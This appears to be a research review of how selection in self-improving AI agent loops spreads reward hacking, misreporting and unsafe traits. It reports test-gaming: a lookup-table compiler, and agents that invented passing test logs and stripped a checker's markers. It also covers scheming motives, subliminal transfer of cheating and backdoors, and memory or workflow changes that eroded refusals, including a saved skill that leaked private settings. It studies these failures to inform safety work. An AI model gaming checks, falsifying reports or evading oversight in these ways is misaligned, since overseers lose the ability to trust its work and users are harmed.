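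Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two independent parts, real capability and success in deceiving human evaluators. Under the same conditions, selection drives both to their maximum, since the highest total requires the highest value of each. This result depends on the two parts being independent. If deceiving evaluators made an agent less capable, the highest total might include little deception. Harris suggests that automatic scoring would remove the reward for deceiving people, though agents could still exploit flaws in the scorer.

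### Traits that come along

A trait can spread without affecting the score. Suppose deleting files without asking doesn't change an agent's score, but half of the agents that game the tests do it, compared with a fifth of the honest ones. As the gaming agents become more common, the share of agents that delete files without asking rises from 23% to 43% over the ten generations.

When selecting for one trait also changes another, biologists call the change in the second a correlated response. The same effect made the model in the earlier self-training example less likely to admit doubt.

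Two traits may appear together because one edit causes both. For example, an instruction to finish quickly might help an agent fix more bugs and also stop it from asking questions. Or the traits may have started in the same variant by chance. A later edit or a merge with another variant can then separate them without lowering the score.

One can find out which is true by changing only the trait and testing again. The cautious prompt C in the toy loop fixed only 6 of 20 bugs. If C fixes more without its instruction to ask before deleting files, caution lowers the score, and selection will keep favoring prompts without it. If the result stays the same over repeated tests, caution just happened to be in a weak prompt, and someone could add it to a strong one.

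### Drift

Some drift is due to chance, which matters most in small populations. Suppose a loop has ten agents, one of which games the tests, and draws ten offspring at random in proportion to score. Even though gaming raises its score, that agent has a 24% chance of leaving no offspring, in which case gaming dies out. A trait with no effect on the score would die out 35% of the time. Because these chances are so close, a single run of a small loop can't show whether selection or luck removed a trait. If 100 of 1,000 agents gamed the tests, gaming would almost never die out in one generation.

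Other drift has a consistent direction: retraining can erode skills that the new data doesn't exercise, and language models tend to move the code they edit towards certain structures. Repeating the experiment won't distinguish this kind of drift from selection, because both change traits in the same direction every time. A better control is a loop that makes the same kinds of edits but chooses parents at random, so that any consistent change must come from the editing. The STOP paper used a similar approach, counting how often GPT-4's rewrites bypassed the sandbox before any selection.

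### Luck at the top

The best score on a noisy test usually overstates the winner's ability, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. This is the winner's curse. If scores and luck both follow a bell curve, the size of the effect is easy to calculate:

expected lead on a new test = observed lead × share of the variance that is not luck

The variance measures how widely the scores are spread. If half of it comes from luck, we should expect half of the best variant's lead over the average to come from luck too. For example, if the average variant scores 50% and the best scores 70%, we should expect the best to score about 60% on a new test.

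Luck can easily account for half the variance in scores on a small benchmark. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, its scores will have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the real abilities of the agents being compared also have a standard deviation of 11 points, half the variance is luck. With 80 tasks, luck's share falls to a fifth.

Luck slows selection for every trait, because the offspring of a lucky variant inherit its traits but not its luck. Luck can also favour variants with erratic scores. Suppose two kinds of agent both average 50%, but the standard deviation of their scores is 5 points for the steady kind and 15 for the erratic kind. A loop that keeps only agents scoring above 60% will keep about 2% of the steady agents and 25% of the erratic ones. If erratic behaviour is a lasting trait, the offspring will inherit it.

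### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. A common version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways this can happen:

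- **Regressional:** The measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so the top scorers are usually less good than they look. The winner's curse is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** The measure and the goal go together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Shorter prompts might be clearer up to a point, but a loop that rewarded brevity could end with prompts too short to be useful.
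- **Causal:** The measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers that are better because they are more informative. A loop that can edit answers may add words without adding information.
- **Adversarial:** The system being measured manipulates the measure. The gaming agents belong here if they exploit the tests deliberately, but a loop can also select for a trick that no agent planned.

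Strong selection does more damage when large errors in the score are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the score as success at the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, large ones are rare and selection does little damage. If extreme errors are more common than extreme success at the goal, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among them a higher score can mean a worse result.

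A loophole in a scorer can produce this kind of extreme error. The program that left out nearly all of its database transactions far outscored every program that didn't cheat, so stricter selection would have made it more certain to be chosen. Better programmers may also be better at finding loopholes, in which case the error depends on ability. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the mathematics to cases like this.

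*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested the effect on language models. The experiments optimised answers for a proxy, a model trained to imitate a "gold" scorer that stood in for human judgment. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell while the proxy score kept rising. According to the paper, these results probably don't cover deliberate manipulation, because the models of 2022 were too weak for it. Current agents sometimes cheat on tests, so the results may understate the problem.

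### How offspring inherit traits

Selection has a lasting effect only on traits that offspring inherit. In language models, they can do so in five main ways:

| Route | How the trait passes on | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exactly in a copy, partly after retraining or merging | No |
| Code | Exactly, except where an edit changes it | Yes |
| Prompts | Word for word, unless a model rewrites them | Yes |
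| Memory | Later runs read notes that earlier runs left | Yes, if the notes are in plain language |
| Training data | A new model learns from an older one's output | Only in part |

Traits spread in a less orderly way through memory than through code or prompts. If many agents running the same model share notes, a habit can spread between agents that aren't related by descent, and notes that get reused more often can spread whether or not they improve the score.

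Training data is the most surprising route, because it can pass on traits that don't appear in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Instruct a model, called the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of random three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
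3. Train a copy of the original model, called the student, on these numbers without the instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student may choose cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with several models. It also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning instead of numbers, but it generally doesn't occur when the teacher and student come from different base models.

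Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns to predict those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the team removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place, nearly all the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

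The effect is fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it appeared only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, one student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the test used the same standing prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no such prompt. Demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

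Subliminal learning can also pass on cheating. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used an evolution strategy to find a shift in a teacher model's internal activity that made it hack a chess game in nearly every episode. They then trained students on 100,000 number sequences that the teacher wrote. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers with random shifts, hacked in at most 7.3%, so training on number sequences alone did not cause the increase.

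Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number sequences, the students answered in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts with male names or no names, so an audit without female names would have missed the backdoor.

In the chess experiment and the main backdoor experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next piece of text, which contain more information than the text itself. A backdoor still transferred when students learned only from the text, but the effect was weaker, even with a dataset 50 times larger. Skills can also pass through ordinary text. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions, and training on its answers raised a student's letter-counting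 accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A model from another family gained nothing from the same kind of data.

Training a student on its own text doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour can pass from a teacher to a student even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it.

Self-training loops often meet the main condition for subliminal learning, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it share a base model. If one generation acquires a bad habit, it may pass the habit on even when a filter keeps only correct answers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) focuses particularly on traits that nobody has thought to test for. It is still unknown how often this happens in practice. The experiments used teachers with strong, deliberately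 induced traits, and Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### Different motives, same score

Even when a loop clearly selects for a behaviour, it may be unclear from the score what motivates that behaviour. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe a model as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. To predict which patterns will be influential after training, they draw a causal diagram and ask how much each pattern's actions would help that pattern keep its influence.

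In this framework, a motive is a pattern that favours actions expected to produce a particular result. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model has feelings or a single long-term goal.

Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good grade from another model. Three kinds of motive could lead it to earn the maximum:

- It may seek reward, or seek to be selected.
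- It may want something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an agent a schemer.
- It may have a collection of narrower drives, such as passing every test, even a faulty one, and pleasing the grader.

The gaming agents in the worked example could have any of these motives. As long as they all score 0.70, the loop copies them at the same rate, and the Price equation predicts the same rise in gaming. An agent that tries to do what its developers intended may score lower, because it won't write a wrong answer to pass a faulty test.

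The agents' motives matter once training ends. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a schemer would likely try to disable oversight or gain power when it has the chance. An agent with only narrow drives that fit its training tasks is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

Developers can look for evidence beyond the score. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest credibly offering an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that seeks reward should accept, even if accepting leads developers to retrain it. An agent that wants to stay in use should refuse, and so should an honest agent. If developers repeatedly discard the agents that accept, they may select for honest agents, but also for schemers that recognise the test.

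### Prior habits and other objections

Selection can act only on behaviour that occurs, and a model's earlier training strongly affects what it tries. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without finding some of the cheats that would have earned more reward. They compare selection to updating a prior belief on evidence. A motive that earns slightly less reward may still be the most likely outcome if it was much more common before selection.

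*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing before anyone selects them for performance. Natural selection had no comparable starting point. Honesty is more likely to become one of a model's motives if the model understands the concept, though understanding it isn't enough to make the model honest.

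However, a good starting point may only delay the spread of gaming. If gaming begins at 0.1% in the worked example instead of 10%, it reaches just 3% after ten generations, but 46% after twenty. Prior habits therefore protect more in a short run than in a long one, and most when gaming never appears.

The order of events in training can matter too. If training penalises an obvious cheat early, the model may never try a subtler version that would have scored higher. The final result then depends on the whole history of training, so a single diagram of causes and effects can't predict it well.

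Readers of the original post also objected to counting possible motives. There may be far more long-term goals that lead to scheming than ways of seeking reward, but the number matters only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them. Another objection was that developers also shape motives with written principles and documents about the model's character, which are hard to fit into a theory about reward. Mallen replied that the diagram can include any process that affects which patterns gain influence, though the selection mechanism may then be complicated.

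*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the theory leaves out a model's own reflection on what it should want, which might be the most important cause of its motives. It also predicts that shared memory, communication between agents and continued learning will change motives while the models are in use. A motive could then spread among agents even if it never helped any of them score well in training.

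## Does selection on test scores breed cheating?

Selection on test scores can produce cheating, even in programs that have no understanding of tests. Researchers who evolved small programs and simulated creatures saw this long before language models existed. But language models are trained on text about tests and the ways people get around them, so a loop built on one may only be spreading a tendency the model already had. This makes it harder to tell how much of the cheating selection has created.

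### Cheating before language models

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolution experiments with unexpected results. In one 1994 experiment, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move over land and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over instead of walking.

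Correcting a flawed score sometimes led to a new loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored how high their centre of gravity got, so some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far a creature's lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and scored almost ten times better without jumping, by kicking the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled over.

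Another case is GenProg, which resembles today's coding agents. It evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the number of tests they pass. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In a different experiment, one variant deleted the files that contained the correct answers. The scorer then gave every program a perfect score, so selection couldn't favour the variant that had cheated.

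The best-known case comes from Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and can copy faster if they perform certain tasks. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from getting faster so that he could study something else. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line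 of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

The test deleted organisms that copied quickly while it was measuring them, so the only fast mutants to survive were those that copied slowly during the test. This shows that selection can create cheating out of random mutations, even when nobody rewards deception. We can't tell from this case how often that happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and picked the best of 90 submissions.

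### Visible gains without real ones

The main attempt to measure the problem in language model agents is *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a workshop study from Weco AI. It used the models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In each run, an agent spent 100 steps improving a piece of code, and a search chose which versions to build on based on their scores on a visible test. The team also scored the code on a held-out test that was closer to real use.

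On 43 tasks from Kernel-Bench, the agents tried to speed up a routine that runs on a graphics processor. The visible score was the speed of the routine alone, and the held-out score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. On 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the visible score covered a limited set of the test cases and the held-out score covered the full set. The visible score rose without any real gain in 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones.

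The study counts all these cases as reward hacking. That includes exploits, such as code that works only for the input sizes in the test, but also ordinary overfitting, which is how the study defines hacking on ALE-Bench. Even a routine that really is faster counts if it doesn't speed up training of the whole model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating more narrowly, as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. An overfitted scheduling program does neither. The two headline rates therefore show how often a visible gain was not real, and agents probably cheated deliberately much less often.

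The differences between models also suggest that the rates don't measure a stable tendency to cheat. In the basic version of the agent, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on Kernel-Bench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on Kernel-Bench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%). The ALE-Bench figures are uncertain, though, because they come from so few problems.

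The study reports that the rate of reward hacking on Kernel-Bench rose from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100. Each figure is the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one, which may be why the later figure is lower than 73.8%.

A widening gap between visible and real gains doesn't necessarily mean that agents cheated more as they went on. The search keeps its best visible result, so the number of tasks with a visible gain can only increase. If real gains are rare throughout, the gap will widen even if the agents' behaviour never changes.

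The team also tested a remedy. At some steps, the model received the history of the search and judged whether it was exploiting the test. If it found probable hacking, later prompts included a warning. The table shows the rate of reward hacking, averaged over the three models:

| When the model reviewed the search | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
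| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best result helped the most on Kernel-Bench and did the most harm on ALE-Bench. Random reviews helped at 15% of steps but not at 10% or 20%, for no obvious reason, so that benefit may not be reliable. The reviews changed only the prompts. The visible score still determined which versions survived, so a version that scored well by exploiting the test kept its advantage.

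### A lookup table instead of a compiler

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same team, gives a clear case of selection replacing honest work with a cheat. It has 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that check each feature separately and held-out tests that check whether the features work together.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version was a 2,900-line table that stored the correct output for each visible test program. The search selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

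Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. More often, a program handled each feature correctly on its own but failed when a test combined several. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores, so much of the gap probably reflects a lack of skill.

SpecBench also compares three search methods, which helps to isolate the effect of selection. Two favour versions with high visible scores. The third, Linear, always continues from the latest version and returns the last one, whatever its score. With the coding agent Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three methods, so selection between versions seems to have made little difference. Results for other agents were mixed. OpenCode did better on the held-out tests with Linear than with one of the selective methods.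 But even under Linear, the agent could run the visible tests and adjust its code to pass them, which may be enough to produce most of the gap.

Neither more search nor better visible tests reliably closed the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's invented logs

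The Darwin Gödel Machine produced two kinds of false success. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes one in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. An agent wrote a log showing that its tests had run and passed, though it had never run them. The false log then became part of the text the agent was working from, so it later treated its changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model tended to write a tool request and an invented result as plain text instead of using the tool. Selection probably did not favour this habit, because the benchmark ran its own tests and an invented log couldn't raise the agent's score. If anything, falsely reporting that its code worked would make the agent less likely to fix it.

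The team then tried to select against the habit by giving agents a new fitness score, up to 2 points, for using tools without inventing results. To detect invented results, the system added special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool instead of using one. The agents couldn't see the checking code.

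After 150 iterations, one agent had scored 1.67 with real improvements, including a step that removed invented tool use from the model's output. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had removed the markers the checker relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker then found no invented tool use, although the model was still producing it. A loop that kept only the top scorer would have discarded the agent with real improvements.

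The team caught the cheat because the archive recorded every change to the code. They also found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code, though hiding it did not stop the cheating entirely.

### Did selection create the cheating?

In the marker experiment, a single edit produced the cheat, and selection could only spread it afterwards. In the STOP experiment, a few of GPT-4's rewrites bypassed the sandbox before any selection. Both examples suggest that selection mostly spreads cheats the model has already produced.

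*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, though with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. The models had to solve number puzzles by editing two files, one with the puzzle and one with the code that checked the answer. A model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with one of the files. Six of the eight models got better at the puzzles without learning to cheat. The other two learned to cheat from the reward alone.

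The team then took the models that hadn't learned to cheat and trained them on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, so the filter couldn't remove them. After this training the models still almost never cheated, but once reinforcement learning began, two of them went on to cheat over 96% of the time. They also cheated on other coding tests. Another model of similar size, trained on the same examples, hardly cheated at all.

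How a model cheated also depended on its training. One of the models that had seen o4-mini's solutions cheated by rewriting the check, as o4-mini sometimes had. Another, which learned from reward alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the DeepSeek model trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated far more than its sibling model, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this only suggestive because it involves a single family of models. Selection on a score doesn't always increase cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% along one line of evolved agents.

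If selection mainly amplifies existing habits, the choice of model matters a great deal, because current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

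Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

Even the lowest rate may not be low enough for an evolutionary search. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and each has a 0.8% chance of containing a cheat. There is a 55% chance that at least one of them does. If that program gets the top score, the search will select it. Gray Swan's tasks differ from those in an evolutionary loop, so the rate in such a loop could be higher or lower.

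### How cheats spread by copying

Many loops show the model earlier programs and their scores, which gives cheats another way to spread. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) kept the models' weights fixed and gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

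Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. This may be a problem for archives that keep failed variants and show them to the model. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to evolution, in which agents worked in a chain and each saw programs by the previous agent that had passed a flawed test. Only the first agent had learned to cheat in training. When the tasks were easy enough for honest programs to pass regularly, cheating programs usually became rarer along the chain. On hard tasks, they often persisted and sometimes became more common.

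A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose 1% of the passing programs are cheats and each agent sees five programs. About 5% of agents see a cheat, and if a tenth of them copy it, about 0.5% of all attempts are cheats that pass. If 80% of honest attempts also pass, the share of cheats among passing programs falls from 1% to 0.6% in the next set. If only 30% of honest attempts pass, it rises to 1.6%.

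One kind of cheat also changed as it passed along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, with agents justifying it more often and more persuasively. The test didn't measure persuasiveness, but agents may have been more likely to copy a cheat that seemed legitimate. That would be selection for being copied, separate from selection on the score.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning by using prior knowledge of how tests work. Vaid cites the study as evidence that cheating can spread to unrelated tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, the study also found misaligned reasoning behind final answers that seemed safe.

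The study suggests that selecting for cheating in loops that evolve or retrain weights could also bring in other harmful traits. It was not an evolutionary experiment, though, because no variants competed to be copied.

In a loop that doesn't change the model's weights, a cheating habit can persist only in text or code. Vaid tested how far the habit carries over by giving agents a second problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

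## What happens to safety and honesty as agents improve themselves?

Agents can become less safe by learning from ordinary work, even when nobody attacks them and no score rewards harm. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, named this misevolution. They looked for it in four parts of an agent: its weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the series of model calls it makes for each task. For three of these, they compared how agents responded to harmful requests before and after improving themselves:

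| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The repairs were extra safety training for the weights and a cautionary instruction in the prompt for the other two. Each helped, but none fully restored the original level of safety.

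Comparing an agent before and after self-improvement doesn't show what caused a change in its safety or honesty. The cause could be selection on the score, or drift that would have happened whatever the scores were. An agent with a memory may also just imitate its records of past work, in which it usually completed tasks rather than declining them.

### Retraining on harmless tasks

Shao and colleagues tested four models trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model sets its own coding tasks, and all four were less safe than the models they started from. The team also repeated the training on two models, testing their safety every 10 steps, and found that it declined gradually over 200 steps. SEAgent practises computer tasks based on its recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

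In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) did not find this effect from a similar kind of training. They studied models from the same Qwen2.5 family after reinforcement learning on maths or coding problems with checkable answers. The models' safety stayed the same or improved on five sets of harmful prompts.

Their explanation uses the same covariance as the Price equation. For a given prompt, the model could follow many different lines of reasoning. Let s be the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a safe answer. Let w be e^(g/β), where g is its chance of earning the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its original behaviour. At the end of ideal training:

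change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / w̄

If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning earn the reward equally often, the covariance between safety and reward is zero, and selection leaves safety unchanged. But this theory treats each prompt separately and has no term for drift. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so training on maths can change how the model answers a harmful request, even if no answer to that request was ever rewarded.

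The two studies differ in several ways that might explain their results. Absolute Zero's models invented their own tasks, while Cho and colleagues trained some of their models on an existing set of maths problems and stopped early. They also used different safety tests. Neither study retrained a copy of the model on the same tasks with random rewards, which would be a useful control. If the copy's safety fell just as much, the cause would be drift.

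### Remembering past successes

The memory result in the table comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts. It worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds. Shao and colleagues then put its summaries in the prompt and asked for 160 kinds of malicious code. The agent refused less often and successfully carried out 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%. Its weights had not changed, so the cause must be something in the longer prompt.

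It could be the length alone, since long inputs can make models behave differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this possibility. They gave seven models records of their own work on harmless tasks, and safety got worse for every model on all three tests. For five of the models, they then replaced the records with general instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

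| Model | No records | Records of harmless work | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains very little of the increase, so imitation is the most likely cause. Retrieving more records at a time also made the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a record had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved routine procedures or actions that are dangerous only in some situations, such as lighting a flame. But in 18% to 39% of the cases from a household simulation, the record had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents may have seemed safer before only because they couldn't complete the task.

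Selection might still contribute by determining which records an agent keeps. One could test this by comparing an agent that remembers its successes with one that remembers randomly chosen attempts. Zhao and colleagues instead added records of the agent refusing harmful tasks. This prevented much of the decline in safety, but the agent also began to refuse harmless requests.

Memory can also teach an agent to please people in ways that harm them. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in which past records linked an action to good ratings. Leading models repeated the action in 71.8% of cases on average, even when it was clearly wrong, and never did so without the records. One medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested deep breathing. Telling the models to treat the records only as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the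 test shows that models follow misleading records, but not how often agents would accumulate them.

A simulation of customer service gives some evidence that an agent's safety can drop suddenly after one event, unlike the gradual decline during self-training. The agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety had collapsed.

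### Reusable tools and skills

Agents often write insecure tools and use them again. In 25 cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive. A second task called for the same tool in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Shao and colleagues didn't test agents that had to write new code for the second task, which might have been just as insecure, so we can't tell how much of the risk came from reuse.

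The agents were also poor at inspecting other people's code. The team hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked the agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. A warning in the prompt raised this rate to 69.0%. These failures required an attacker and were present from the start, so they don't show a trait changing over time.

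The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing an unsafe influence from where it enters an agent to where it later causes harm. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for skills, the written procedures that an agent saves for later. In each of 25 episodes, an agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, with everything erased except its saved skills. The control was the same agent without saved skills.

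In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves changes. The user wants the hook to send the project's private settings to an outside address, and the agent saves this as its standard procedure. In a later session, the agent sends out the settings again when asked only for the standard hooks.

The experiment tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21, and in 15 the harm carried over to the new session. This is strong evidence that agents can inherit an unsafe trait through text. It doesn't show that harmless work would have produced the trait, because the episodes began with malicious tasks.

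Mao and colleagues greatly improved safety by checking each skill when the agent saved it, removing unsafe passages, and checking it again when a later task retrieved it. On one agent, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a loop that turns records of unsafe behaviour into limited changes to the scaffold, then trains the model to act on them. The loop made agents safer without reducing their capability.

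### A workflow that refused less often

The workflow experiment is the clearest case of selection in the misevolution study. A system called AFlow tried different workflows for 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems, and the team used the one that scored best. In the starting workflow, the model gave one answer. In the winning workflow, it gave three and then chose or combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed answer. When the request is for malicious code, a detailed answer is more harmful than a refusal.

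A rough calculation suggests that the extra attempts could explain most of the change. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because a model tends to refuse the same requests each time.

If this explanation is right, the loss of caution is a correlated response. The loop selected workflows that make several attempts because they solve more coding problems, and making several attempts also increased compliance with harmful requests. Adding the three-attempt step to the original workflow by hand could test this. Repeating the search with workflows chosen at random could show whether refusals fall without selection.

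### Shortcuts and group pressure

An agent's experience can override a habit that its developers deliberately trained. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Tipping Process*, first with a single agent and then with groups.

The single agent solved maths problems and could either write code to help, which lost it 0.7 points, or reason without code, which lost it 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points. The agent could solve easy problems either way, so it gained 1.0 points without code and 0.5 with it. It then faced hard problems, which were worth 5 points and often required code. Two versions of the Qwen model had been trained specifically to use code, one with GRPO and the other with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one of two sample answers.

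| Model | Used code on hard problems, at first | In round 5 | Hard problems solved, at first | In round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
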